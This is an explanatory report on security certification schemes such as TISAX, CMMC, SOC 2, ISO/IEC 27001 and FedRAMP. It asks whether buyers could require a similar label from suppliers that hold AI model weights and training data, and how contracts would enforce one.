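# Security certification that buyers require from suppliers of AI model weights and training data

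## What a buyer-required security label is, and what AI suppliers are certified for today

In some industries, buyers award certain contracts only to suppliers that hold a security label. The label records that an outside firm, the assessor, audited the supplier's information security and found that it met a named set of requirements at a stated level. The label is valid for a stated period and covers a stated scope, which is the set of sites, systems and activities that the assessor examined.

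The car industry has used a scheme of this kind, TISAX (Trusted Information Security Assessment Exchange), since 2016. The US defence department has another for its contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current models, also entrust valuable secrets to suppliers, but a similar label for these suppliers is still a proposal. Today, AI suppliers can show general certificates, most of which exist to reassure customers about the customers' own data.

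### How the car industry's label works

A car maker that sends drawings of an unreleased model to a parts supplier wants some proof that the drawings will stay secret. The German car industry's association, the VDA, therefore adapted the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 into a common questionnaire, the Information Security Assessment (ISA). But car makers read its requirements differently, and some accepted a supplier's self-assessment while others sent auditors on site. Suppliers complained that they had to show the same measures to one auditor after another, according to the ENX Association's handbook, *Get through the TISAX assessment process and share the assessment result* (Gleich, 2025). In response, car makers and suppliers in an ENX working group set up TISAX, which ENX runs.

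When *m* buyers each audit the same *n* suppliers, sharing results could cut the number of audits from as many as *m* × *n* to *n*. Ten car makers with a hundred suppliers in common would go from a possible 1,000 audits to 100. This only works if the buyers accept the same requirements and one scope suits them all, so TISAX standardises both.

The process starts when a car maker asks a supplier to prove a defined level of security management. The level depends on how much harm would follow if the protected information leaked, changed or became unavailable, which TISAX calls the protection need. The supplier registers with the ENX Association, pays a fee, accepts the same terms as every other participant, and defines the scope of its assessment. To satisfy the car maker, the scope must cover every part of the company that handles the car maker's confidential information.

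The supplier then chooses an assessor from ENX's approved audit providers and signs a separate contract with it. The assessor checks the supplier against the ISA, scoring how well established its security processes are, and does further checks if the supplier does not pass the first time. Once the supplier passes, the assessor issues a report, and the supplier receives one or more labels valid for up to three years.

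In the last step, the exchange that gives the scheme its name, the supplier shares its result with chosen partners through ENX's platform. The report has several levels of detail, and the supplier chooses the most detailed level each partner may read. Everyone on the platform has accepted the same confidentiality rules. These rules matter because an audit report can reveal a company's weak points. ENX calls the audited company an "active participant" and the company that receives the result a "passive participant". A company can be both. For example, a dashboard manufacturer may hold a label for its car-maker customers and ask its own software contractor to get one too.

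The first participants registered on 28 June 2016. *10 Years of TISAX* (Magić, 2026) reports that, ten years later, assessors had examined more than 21,000 locations, and more than 5,000 active users from over ten vehicle manufacturers and thousands of suppliers were consulting the results. These are ENX's own counts, published for the anniversary. The 21,000 figure counts locations, so a supplier with twenty plants may appear twenty times. It also appears to be cumulative, so the number of locations with a valid label on a given day is probably lower. The figures show that an industry can run a shared audit scheme at scale, but they don't measure whether the audited companies became harder to break into.

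### What an AI label would protect, and who holds it

In AI, model weights and training data take the place of the car maker's drawings. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's permission or monitoring. Training data is the material a model learns from. It includes text gathered from the internet, examples that experts write to order, their ratings of a model's answers, and the developer's instructions to those experts. The instructions may be as sensitive as the rest of the data, since they reveal which abilities the developer is trying to build and how.

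Security specialists divide protection into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy an asset, integrity means that nobody can alter it without authorisation, and availability means that its rightful users can get it when they need it. The obvious fear for weights is a loss of confidentiality, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Training data also raises a serious integrity problem, because someone who slips altered examples into a dataset may change how the finished model behaves, and the developer may not notice. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Those weights are no longer confidential, but users still need to know that the file they run is the one the developer released.

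Frontier AI has at least four supply relationships in which one party holds something that another needs protected.

Mercor, one of the larger vendors that supply data to AI developers, recruits professionals to write and grade training material. Its job advertisement *Security GRC Lead* (2026), for a governance, risk and compliance role, says the company holds training data, evaluations and human-feedback pipelines for the frontier AI laboratories, along with payment and identity records for more than 300,000 experts. It also says the new employee will have to respond to audits by Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. A single vendor may therefore hold sensitive material from several direct competitors, and a break-in there could expose all of them.

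Cloud hosts also supply developers by renting them the computers used to train and run models, so the weights sit on machines that the host owns and maintains. Neither company can secure the weights alone, because the developer controls the software and the accounts while the host controls the building, the hardware and the layer that separates tenants.

Outside evaluators test models for developers, often before release, and usually hold little of the developer's material. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in its Transparency Hub (updated in July 2026) that external evaluators reach its models through an API, a connection for sending requests and receiving answers. The weights stay with Anthropic, which also reports that it applies settings that prevent storage of the content when an evaluation is eligible for them. Evaluators still learn things that competitors would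 like to know. METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, counts the performance, identity and even the existence of unreleased models among its most sensitive data.

Finally, developers supply customers. A bank that subscribes to ChatGPT or Claude sends in documents and questions and wants assurance that they will not leak. Here the developer is the supplier and the asset belongs to the bank, whereas in the other three relationships the developer is the buyer and the asset is its own. A certificate that an AI company obtained to reassure customers like the bank may therefore have little bearing on how well the company protects its model weights.

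Developers already set security conditions for their suppliers. Anthropic says vendors that store, process or host its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold "recognized certifications". Its public summary does not name the certifications or set a level. Mercor, a vendor, describes its compliance record in a job advertisement as a "sales gate" for every contract of $50 million or more. It expects roughly one large customer audit a quarter, at the standard of a big accounting firm, and promises to answer customers' security questionnaires within 48 hours. The advertisement may overstate the importance of the work. Even so, the situation resembles the car industry before TISAX, with the same supplier proving much the same things to several buyers in turn.

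### The certificates that exist

Five frameworks come up repeatedly in AI companies' disclosures or in guidance for auditing those companies. They differ in who writes the requirements and who decides what the auditor looks at. The second difference matters more for weights and training data.

| Framework | Who sets the requirements | Who sets the scope | Must weights and training data be in it? |
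|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets criteria; the company states its own controls | The company | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | The company | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | The company | No |
| FedRAMP | The US federal government | The provider draws a boundary around a cloud service, subject to government review | Only where they form part of that service |
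| AI Controls Matrix | The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit | The provider's role in the AI supply chain | Auditors should confirm that training environments and data pipelines are; weights come in through particular controls |

SOC 2 is the most common of the five and the easiest to misread. It is an independent accountant's opinion on a description that the company wrote, and strictly speaking not a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly six or twelve months.

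Companies normally show these reports only to customers and partners, but METR has published its own in full. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report on the platform where METR runs its tests of AI models. METR wrote the description of the platform, selected the criteria and listed its controls. Of the five categories that the accountants' institute offers (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), it chose only security. METR also decided which systems to cover. It included the machines that run the evaluations, the data stores and the proxy through which staff reach developers' models. It excluded the "sandboxes" in which its own programmers try things out and the services of Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform.

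The accounting firm, Insight Assurance, concluded in December 2025 that the description was fair and the controls suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. Its opinion holds only if METR's controls operated effectively, which a Type 1 examination does not test, and if Amazon applied the complementary controls that METR's design assumes. None of this is irregular, and METR's boundary may well be sensible for an organisation of about thirty people. But a buyer who knows only that a supplier "has SOC 2" has to read the description to find out which systems the accountant examined and against which criteria. A developer could put its weight storage at the centre of a SOC 2 description, but the framework does not require it.

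ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation identifies its security risks and decides what to do about them. An outside certification body audits the system and issues a certificate. According to Gleich, the company is completely free to choose which part of itself the system covers, and the audit follows that choice, whereas TISAX predefines the scope of the assessment.

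For AI, the most important difference between ISO/IEC 27001 and TISAX may be what the audit covers. A developer can hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the service it sells while leaving out its research computers, where the newest and most valuable weights are likely to be. Under a rule modelled on TISAX, the audit would have to cover every part of the supplier that touched the buyer's weights or training data.

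ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the counterpart for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) defines it as a standard for setting up and continually improving an AI management system so that AI is used responsibly, ethically and effectively. When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, it listed policies for ethical and secure development, testing and monitoring of the systems' behaviour, openness towards users, and clear responsibilities. Security is only one part of that list. A buyer worried about theft of weights learns that the company has a process for managing AI risks in general, which is useful but doesn't show how well the weights are protected.

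FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, comes closest to a buyer-required label. US federal agencies use it to decide which cloud services they may buy, and outside assessors evaluate those services. Its levels (Low, Moderate and High) reflect how much harm a security failure would do to the agency. However, FedRAMP is centred on protecting the government's information. It covers model weights as part of the service that processes that information, and would ordinarily not cover a copy kept elsewhere for research.

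The AI Controls Matrix is the only one of the five that deals directly with how models are made. The Cloud Security Alliance released version 1.1 in June 2026, with guidance for several kinds of company, including "model providers", which develop, train and distribute models. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) groups the controls into 18 domains and bases the scope of an independent assessment on the components, processes and data for which the provider is responsible. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is more concrete. It directs auditors to obtain any existing SOC 2 or ISO reports and confirm that the audit covered training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. They should also check that audits happen at least once a year and account for material changes, such as a new model architecture.

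The same guidelines direct auditors to verify that weights and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) are signed, version-controlled and validated before deployment. A digital signature lets a recipient detect tampering, so this control protects integrity, but it does little for confidentiality because a thief can copy a signed file as easily as an unsigned one. Another control, on API security, mentions model theft and the protection of training data, but in the context of attacks through the API. The guidelines are the best existing starting point for an AI label's list of requirements, although they leave auditors to apply professional judgement. A label would also need fixed levels and a buyer that insisted on one of them.

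### What two developers and two data vendors can show

OpenAI publishes the clearest scope information of the large developers. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, is a table showing which frameworks cover each product. It lists eight business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API platform and the programming tool Codex. Six are in scope for all three frameworks shown: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, which extends the management system to personal data. Two further products, versions of ChatGPT and the API for government users, have FedRAMP authorization at the Low and Moderate levels and Level 2 status in a similar programme run by the state of Texas.

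Every row in the grid is a product for sale. The grid has no row for the clusters on which OpenAI trains its models, the storage that holds their weights, or the datasets it commissions from vendors. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and uses four of the accountants' five categories, leaving out processing integrity. When OpenAI announced its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, it described a management system for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Neither the grid nor the portal lists ISO/IEC 42001, though that does not prove that OpenAI lacks it.

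An examination of the production systems behind OpenAI's API probably covers controls around at least one copy of the model weights, because the API cannot answer a request unless the weights are loaded on a server. The examination need not cover checkpoints from a training run in progress, copies that researchers use for experiments, or unreleased models. OpenAI makes its SOC 2 report available only to authenticated users, so the public cannot check which systems were covered.

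Anthropic's position is similar. For its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, it lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, and SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports. Schellman, an accredited certification body, issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is also Anthropic's only entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. Anthropic has also published its own account of measures that bear directly on its models, including a rule that two people must take part in controlling access to them. The account does not show whether any certificate covers that rule.

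Anthropic also holds a label with most of the formal features of a TISAX label. It comes from a public buyer, the Texas Department of Information Resources, whose *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) gives a level (Level 2), a start date of 9 April 2026 and an expiry date of 8 April 2029. But the accompanying service description covers Claude for Enterprise and the developer API, and its assurances are about customer data, which Anthropic keeps separate for each organisation and does not train on (by default, in the API's case). According to the description, both services run in a production environment that a SOC 2 Type II examination has covered. This again suggests that audited controls help protect the deployed weights, but that the label does not certify the weights themselves.

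Among data vendors, Scale AI has the longest public list of certifications. *Security and Compliance at Scale* describes the infrastructure and operations of its cloud platform as certified and externally audited. The company has announced a SOC 2 Type II report and, separately, FedRAMP authorization at the High level, which is stricter than the Moderate level that OpenAI lists. Under that authorization, Scale AI offers federal agencies its Data Engine, its generative AI platform and a product called Donovan. A developer that commissions training data from Scale AI would still need to ask whether its project runs on the authorized systems, and whether the audits cover the people who write and grade the examples, who may work from home on their own computers.

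Mercor is at an earlier stage. In a September 2026 job advertisement for its first specialist in governance, risk and compliance, Mercor said it had a SOC 2 Type 2 programme running and was still building the system it needed for ISO/IEC 27001. It put its valuation at $10 billion and listed a "customer-data-deletion gap" among the new hire's tasks. Companies seldom disclose such details on their trust pages, and these suggest that large contracts for frontier training data have gone to a supplier whose formal assurance was incomplete.

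### Whether a tiered label for weights or training data exists

As of October 2026, no label appears to certify, at a stated level, that a supplier can protect someone else's model weights or training data. FedRAMP and the Texas programme offer levels for cloud services, and the AI Controls Matrix has requirements for model training, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Scale AI and Mercor disclose no label that combines the two. This conclusion rests on the lack of any disclosure, so it could miss a private arrangement between a developer and its vendors. But a label is commercially useful only if its holder can show it to buyers, and these companies advertise the certificates they have.

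*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, draws on expert interviews and a review of seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It outlines three illustrative regimes for AI developers. The first is a set of mandatory standards that a new federal body would enforce, with developers sorted into tiers by risk. The second would extend FedRAMP to AI, so that developers wanting federal business would need authorization at a High, Medium or Low tier after an audit by an outside assessor. The third is a voluntary certification run by the industry, in which a committee would review each audit and list successful firms in a public registry.

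All three would certify the developer. A label that developers demanded of their data vendors and hosts would need the same parts, but it would certify those suppliers instead. The RAND study's assessment of the voluntary version is relevant to such a label. Mitch and colleagues rated that version medium-low for both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that firms would comply, below the federal authorization on each. These ratings are the researchers' judgement. They reason that firms would have little motive to join a voluntary scheme beyond the embarrassment of being left off the list, and that the people who write its requirements would be tempted to keep them lenient to attract members. A buyer that refuses to sign without the label gives suppliers a much stronger motive, provided that the contract includes the requirement and the buyer holds to it even when the only vendor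 with the right experts has not yet passed.

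## How a contract makes the label binding

A security label becomes binding when the buyer names a level in the tender, refuses to award the contract without it, and can penalise a supplier that loses the label or lied to get it. A buyer that only asks for the label in a questionnaire can still sign with a supplier that has none. CMMC is the clearest example because the US defence department has published rules for all three steps.

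The department began phasing in the scheme on 10 November 2025. It planned to start the second phase a year later, making outside audits a general condition of award, but suspended that phase in July 2026. The suspension was still in force in mid-November, and for now suppliers mostly assess themselves. The steps below describe the scheme as designed.

### From the tender to the award

The department buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive information on their own computers. Their contracts already required them to protect it, but in 2019 the department's Inspector General found that they did so inconsistently. The department created CMMC in response, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Most of the security requirements therefore already existed, and CMMC added a check on whether suppliers met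 them.

The scheme protects two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is anything not meant for the public that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information, which includes many technical drawings, is more sensitive, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy restricts how people may handle it.

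| Level | Information the supplier handles | Security requirements | Who checks, as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The supplier or, if the information is defence-related, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 | A government assessment centre, every three years |

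At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The official in charge of a purchase chooses the level based on the sensitivity of the information the work requires, and a contracting officer states it in the tender. Any company may bid, but the winner must hold the required status by the time of award. Suppose the department wants a drone part whose drawings are controlled, and the tender requires Level 2 with an outside audit. The lowest bidder cannot receive the contract without that audit, even if a qualified rival charges more.

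Two clauses in the department's acquisition rules make the required level binding. Clause 252.204-7025 notifies bidders of the level, and clause 252.204-7021 obliges the contractor to comply with it. A third clause, 252.204-7012, contains the underlying duty to safeguard the information and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. That duty doesn't depend on CMMC, so the suspension didn't affect it.

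According to MSLaw's blog, contracting officers generally had to put the two CMMC clauses in every tender except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, though the department has since changed parts of these rules. The designers of an AI scheme would have to decide whether to copy that exception. A developer sells much the same model to every customer, so a broad exemption for standard products could exclude the models whose weights most need protection.

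Canada is introducing a similar scheme for its defence suppliers, also with three levels and with the required level set for each contract. MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that in the current phase a supplier can bid without certification but may lose the award if it has no valid declaration when the contract is ready to sign. Canada plans to add outside assessments to selected contracts from spring 2027 and to ask for proof of the higher levels at a different point in procurement. Checking at award lets more companies compete, but a company that waits until it has won may not have time to pass the check.

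### How the duty reaches subcontractors

A contractor rarely does all the work itself. If it sends a controlled drawing to a machine shop, a thief can steal the drawing there. Clause 252.204-7012 therefore contains a flow-down term, which requires the contractor to impose the same clause on any subcontractor that handles controlled information for the job. According to Fox Rothschild's *CMMC Level 2 November Deadline Suspended Indefinitely* (2026), another law firm's alert, a contractor using cloud services must also meet the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme. CMMC levels also flow down, so a subcontractor entrusted with protected information needs its own CMMC status.

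Flow-down requirements apply to subcontractors that receive the protected information, so someone has to identify that information. Small defence contractors told a House subcommittee on 18 November 2026 that the government often marks too much information or marks it inconsistently. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports the testimony of Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia that needs outside specialists for work such as heat treatment. Officials tell her company to share only what those specialists need, but she said that nobody can divide an engineering drawing without losing details essential to making the part. If the specialists can't meet the security requirements, the supply chain may lose them.

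Training data would raise the same difficulty. An expert who writes examples for a model has to read the developer's instructions, and removing the revealing parts could make the work impossible. If developers marked everything they sent out as highly sensitive, every small subcontractor would need the top certification level, and many would drop out or ignore the rule.

Two other witnesses at the hearing proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work on sensitive material without building their own systems to store it. Giddens replied that workers on a shop floor would still need printed drawings at the machine. Experts can write training data without paper, so the idea may suit AI work better than manufacturing.

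### What a lapse or a false statement costs

A Level 2 status from a self-assessment is valid for three years but lapses early if the company doesn't make its yearly affirmation, according to *About CMMC* from the US Department of War (the defence department's second name since September 2025). A company whose status has lapsed can't win new work that requires it.

False statements carry a heavier penalty under the False Claims Act, a federal law against cheating the government. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), explains how the Act applies to a contractor's yearly affirmation, which is a certification to the federal government. If the certification is false, the contractor may owe three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each claim. The government need not prove a deliberate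 lie, because the law also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. Current and former employees can bring a case and share in the money recovered, so the people most likely to know about a false score have a reason to report it.

Fuentes and colleagues cite a $4.6 million settlement over inflated self-assessment scores and an $875,000 settlement over missing controls and false scores. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a company called Logzone paid roughly $500,000 to resolve allegations about a nearly perfect score that a defence department audit had found to be wildly inaccurate. These settlements show that a company can report a near-perfect score without being anywhere close to it, and that the government may only find out by sending its own auditors, though they are too few to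 show how common false scores are.

A private buyer has no equivalent of this law. If a data vendor lied to an AI developer about its label, the developer would have to sue under ordinary contract or fraud law and would usually have to prove its loss. That could be difficult if instructions leaked and it was unclear whether a competitor had used them. A developer that wanted to be able to enforce the condition would probably have the contract require the vendor to report a lapse within days, allow the developer to stop sending data and terminate, and perhaps set a fixed payment for a false statement.

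### How the department suspended the outside audits

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *CMMC Phase 2 a Pause Not a Pass* (2026) explains that CMMC levels depend on the type and sensitivity of the information, while its phases are steps in the rollout. The department planned to complete the rollout over 36 months. Phase 1 relied mainly on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, Phase 2 would have made an outside audit a condition of award for contractors handling controlled information.

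On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), argued that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work. A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme. The department also ordered contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from open tenders and, in time, from existing contracts. Contractors whose contracts already contained those requirements remained bound by them until the contracts were formally modified.

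Lawyers disagreed at first about how much discretion was left. Fuentes and colleagues wrote in July that the department could still demand an outside audit for a particular contract. But according to the department's own page, the programme may require only self-assessments during the pause, although the government may still carry out selected assessments itself. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul* (2026) had begun to put the change into the acquisition rules that month. It directs contracting officers to work with purchasing offices to remove or revise CMMC requirements. A memo of 3 September then ordered the removal of all third-party assessment requirements. Washington Technology points out that reversing a binding instruction takes more work than lifting a pause.

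The review drew more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the hold, though companies that answer a request for comments on regulatory burdens may not be typical of all contractors. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC assessors and so has an obvious interest in the outcome, insisted that nothing can replace third-party assessment. By late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems. One witness at the November hearing said the task force saw clearer marking of controlled information as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

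The suspension did not end private demand for the audits. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey of defence contractors by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments and so benefits if companies keep buying them. Only 23.3% of prime contractors, which hold contracts directly with the department, said they were relaxing Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors. Another 39.5% had not decided. Among subcontractors, 10.6% said their primes had paused the requirements, and 76.6% had heard nothing from them about the pause, though that may only mean that nobody has updated the paperwork. A prime contractor can lawfully ask for more than the government does, and some evidently intend to, so a requirement can stay in private contracts after the official policy behind it has ended.

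### What Section 1513 would add for AI

CMMC would not currently normally protect the weights of a commercial AI model, because controlled unclassified information must come from the government or be something a company creates or holds on its behalf. A developer that trains a model for the general market and then sells the defence department access to it creates the weights for itself.

Congress moved to close this gap in December 2025 with a section of the annual defence authorization act. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI and then use the acquisition rules to make contractors follow it. The framework covers any AI system the department acquires and the components involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, model weights, details of methods and algorithms, the data used in development,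 and software for evaluating the system's trustworthiness. The risks listed include theft, tampering, insider threats and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

The requirements must be proportionate to the harm to national security or foreign policy if someone stole or tampered with the technology. They must also fit the task, so a company that only stores a model could have different requirements from the company that trains it. The strictest tier is for the most capable systems, which the best-resourced attackers are most likely to want. It must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. This is probably stricter than CMMC Level 3, which is meant to protect unclassified information on contractors' ordinary business systems.

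Section 1513 applies to any company with an agreement to develop, deploy, store or host covered AI for the department. The section's protections include the data used to develop a model, but a vendor that sold the data to the developer isn't covered, because it has no agreement with the department. Neither is a cloud host whose only contract is with the developer. The section has no flow-down term, which would require contractors to pass its requirements on to their suppliers. The department could add one when it writes the acquisition rule, as it did in clause 252.204-7012. Without one, the developer would decide what security to require of its suppliers.

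The definition also excludes models that the department hasn't acquired. The section would cover a developer's unreleased model only to the extent that it shares code, methods or data with a model the department uses.

Congress wanted the framework to extend existing ones, including CMMC, as far as feasible. That was a natural choice in December 2025, a month after CMMC began to appear in contracts. Seven months later the department suspended CMMC's outside audits, so the AI framework would now extend a scheme that relies mainly on self-assessment. Self-assessment seems a poor match for a tier meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, since a company may be honestly mistaken about whether its defences would hold. Section 1513 also requires the department to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development, which an official could cite in support of light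 requirements.

The law sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress report to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, and the department doesn't have to publish that report. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that CMMC also began in an annual defence act, the one for fiscal 2020, and took years to reach contracts. That act became law in December 2019, and the first CMMC phase started in November 2025. At the same pace, an AI requirement would arrive in late 2031.

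The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two other parts of the same act that could supply some of the content sooner. Section 1512 requires a security policy for AI used inside the department, and Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. If such guidance is public, a private buyer could borrow from it without waiting for the procurement rule.

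### Who runs a scheme and who enforces it

The defence department can insist on a label because it is a very large customer. The RAND study of AI security regimes compares this buying power with two other sources of pressure, law and industry's own initiative. Mitch and colleagues rated their three illustrative regimes, and the option of having no formal regime, on the security they would achieve, the likely rate of compliance, and how well they would limit the burden on industry.

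| Approach | Main reason for a developer to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Limits burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | Legal penalties, up to suspension of operations | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Access to federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Reputation | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low | High |

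This ranking is plausible. A mandate would cover every high-risk developer, whether or not it wanted federal business. The federal route would lose developers if its requirements became too strict, because they could decline to sell to the government. Industry certification ranks below both because its incentives are weak, though Mitch and colleagues add that companies may more sincerely follow rules they helped write.

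Industry schemes can give suppliers strong incentives to take part. No law requires TISAX, for example, but suppliers take part because a car maker may otherwise refuse to work with them.

The security standard for payment cards works in a similar way. The large card companies set up a council that writes the standard, but the council doesn't enforce it. The card companies put the requirement into their agreements with banks, and the banks put it into their agreements with shops. A shop that ignores it may have to pay charges to its bank and may eventually lose the ability to take cards. This shows that an industry can make its own standard hard to refuse, though not how much safer the standard has made card data.

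The RAND comparison combines who runs the scheme with who makes suppliers join it, though a designer can choose these separately. If industry runs the scheme and buyers enforce it, the incentive is much closer to that of the federal route, where a company complies to keep a customer. Buyers also have a reason to resist lenient requirements, because their own secrets are at risk.

This doesn't refute Mitch and colleagues' view of certificates for AI developers, since few of a developer's customers are in the position of a car maker. Their low rating seems right for a label that developers would award to one another, but too pessimistic for one they would demand of their suppliers.

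### Who can dictate terms to whom

In the markets where TISAX and the payment-card standard apply, a few large companies set the terms, and thousands of smaller ones need their business. AI developers seem to hold a similar position in the market for expert-written training data. Mercor, a data vendor that serves several rival developers, would be badly hurt by losing two or three of them at once.

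Buyers can also require certification more easily when contracts are large, because it costs little relative to the contract price. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a CMMC Level 2 audit, pay the assessor and fix whatever was needed to pass. That is a lot for a company of that size, but only about 0.4% of one of the $50 million contracts that Mercor describes. A large vendor would need many more controls and a bigger audit, but it would have good reason to comply even at ten times the cost. Small specialists are the most likely to refuse, because one developer's order may not cover the expense.

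Vendors also have bargaining power. Mercor won large contracts while its formal certification was incomplete, presumably because it could find the right experts quickly. A developer racing to release a model may care more about getting data soon than about waiting for a vendor's audit, and vendors learn from each exception that the condition is negotiable. GAO similarly warned that frequent waivers could undermine CMMC's long-term viability and its purpose of verifying that companies comply. Developers would be in a stronger position if they all accepted the same label and refused to waive it, because a vendor could not then turn to a less demanding developer.

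Customers of AI developers are in a much weaker position. A bank that buys access to a model is one of very many subscribers, and it usually accepts the developer's standard terms or goes elsewhere. If none of the leading developers holds a label for protecting weights, the bank cannot get a labelled supplier by switching between them. It also may not want to pay for a label, because the theft of a model's weights could harm many people outside the contract while leaving the bank's own documents untouched.

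Governments are the main exception, since they have both large budgets and the power to make rules. But even the US defence department must consider, under Section 1513, whether strict terms would slow its access to the best models. Cloud hosts are often as large as the developers that rent from them, so neither side can impose its terms on the other. Contract pressure is therefore likely to work best on data vendors and worst on developers, who hold the most dangerous asset.

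### The duty to check one's own suppliers

A buyer can require its supplier to pass a condition on to subcontractors (flow-down), but the buyer seldom sees the subcontracts and may not know who the subcontractors are. The car industry is trying to solve this by making the check on subcontractors part of the audit. The next version of its requirements catalogue, ISA2027, will apply to TISAX assessments ordered from 1 January 2027.

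Companies that handle information with high protection needs will have to do more to document, review and monitor whether their suppliers meet security requirements, and to provide evidence of this. They must also take account of significant changes, such as a supplier's reorganisation. Magić explains that where protection needs are very high, the suppliers themselves must demonstrate adequate security through a TISAX label, an equivalent third-party assessment, or an appropriate audit of the supplier.

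An assessor deciding whether a company deserves its own label will look at how the company controls its suppliers. Under a similar rule for AI, a data vendor that passed a developer's most sensitive instructions to an unchecked annotation firm would risk its own label and every contract that depended on it, even if the developer did not know about the firm.

Accepting any of three kinds of proof also makes the rule easier to introduce. Few subcontractors would hold an AI label in its early years, and a vendor could audit the others itself in the meantime. The quality of these audits would be uneven, because a vendor that urgently needs a subcontractor has little reason to audit it strictly.

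The new duty will also not apply to every company at once, because existing TISAX labels keep their full validity. A company that orders its assessment in December 2026 could hold a label until late 2029 without having faced the stricter supplier checks.

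## How protection levels would be set for weights and data

A developer has to decide how much protection its weights and data need before it can write a level into a contract. TISAX bases this decision on potential harm, while RAND's scale for AI systems is based on which attackers the system should be able to stop. An AI label would probably need both, because the harm determines which assets are worth the expense and the likely attacker determines which defences would help.

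### Levels based on harm

TISAX has three protection needs: normal, high and very high. The car maker usually classifies its own information and tells the supplier which need applies. According to Gleich, information has a high need for confidentiality if a leak could cause considerable damage, for example to a company's reputation or finances. The need is very high if the damage could be catastrophic or threaten the company's existence. The need for availability depends on how a supplier's failure would affect its customers. A car factory that receives its seats an hour before fitting them may have to stop if the seat maker's systems go down. The seat maker therefore has a high or very high need for availability, even if its designs aren't confidential.

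Every supplier must meet the ISA's basic requirements. Suppliers of information with high protection needs must meet additional requirements, and those with very high needs must meet more on top of these. Letters beside the additional requirements show whether they serve confidentiality (C), integrity (I) or availability (A). Since April 2024, suppliers have been able to get separate labels for confidentiality and availability. According to the audit firm DQS, a supplier entrusted with sensitive information can get the confidentiality label, one whose deliveries matter to the supply chain can get the availability label, and one that does both can get both. The scale seems likely to remain in the new catalogue, since TÜV NORD, another audit firm, still refers to high and very high protection needs in its advice on ISA2027.

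Separate labels for confidentiality and availability would suit AI suppliers. If a data vendor's systems fail for a day, the developer loses a day's work, but nobody can undo a leak of the developer's instructions. The vendor could reasonably get a confidentiality label and skip the cost of proving that its systems never go offline.

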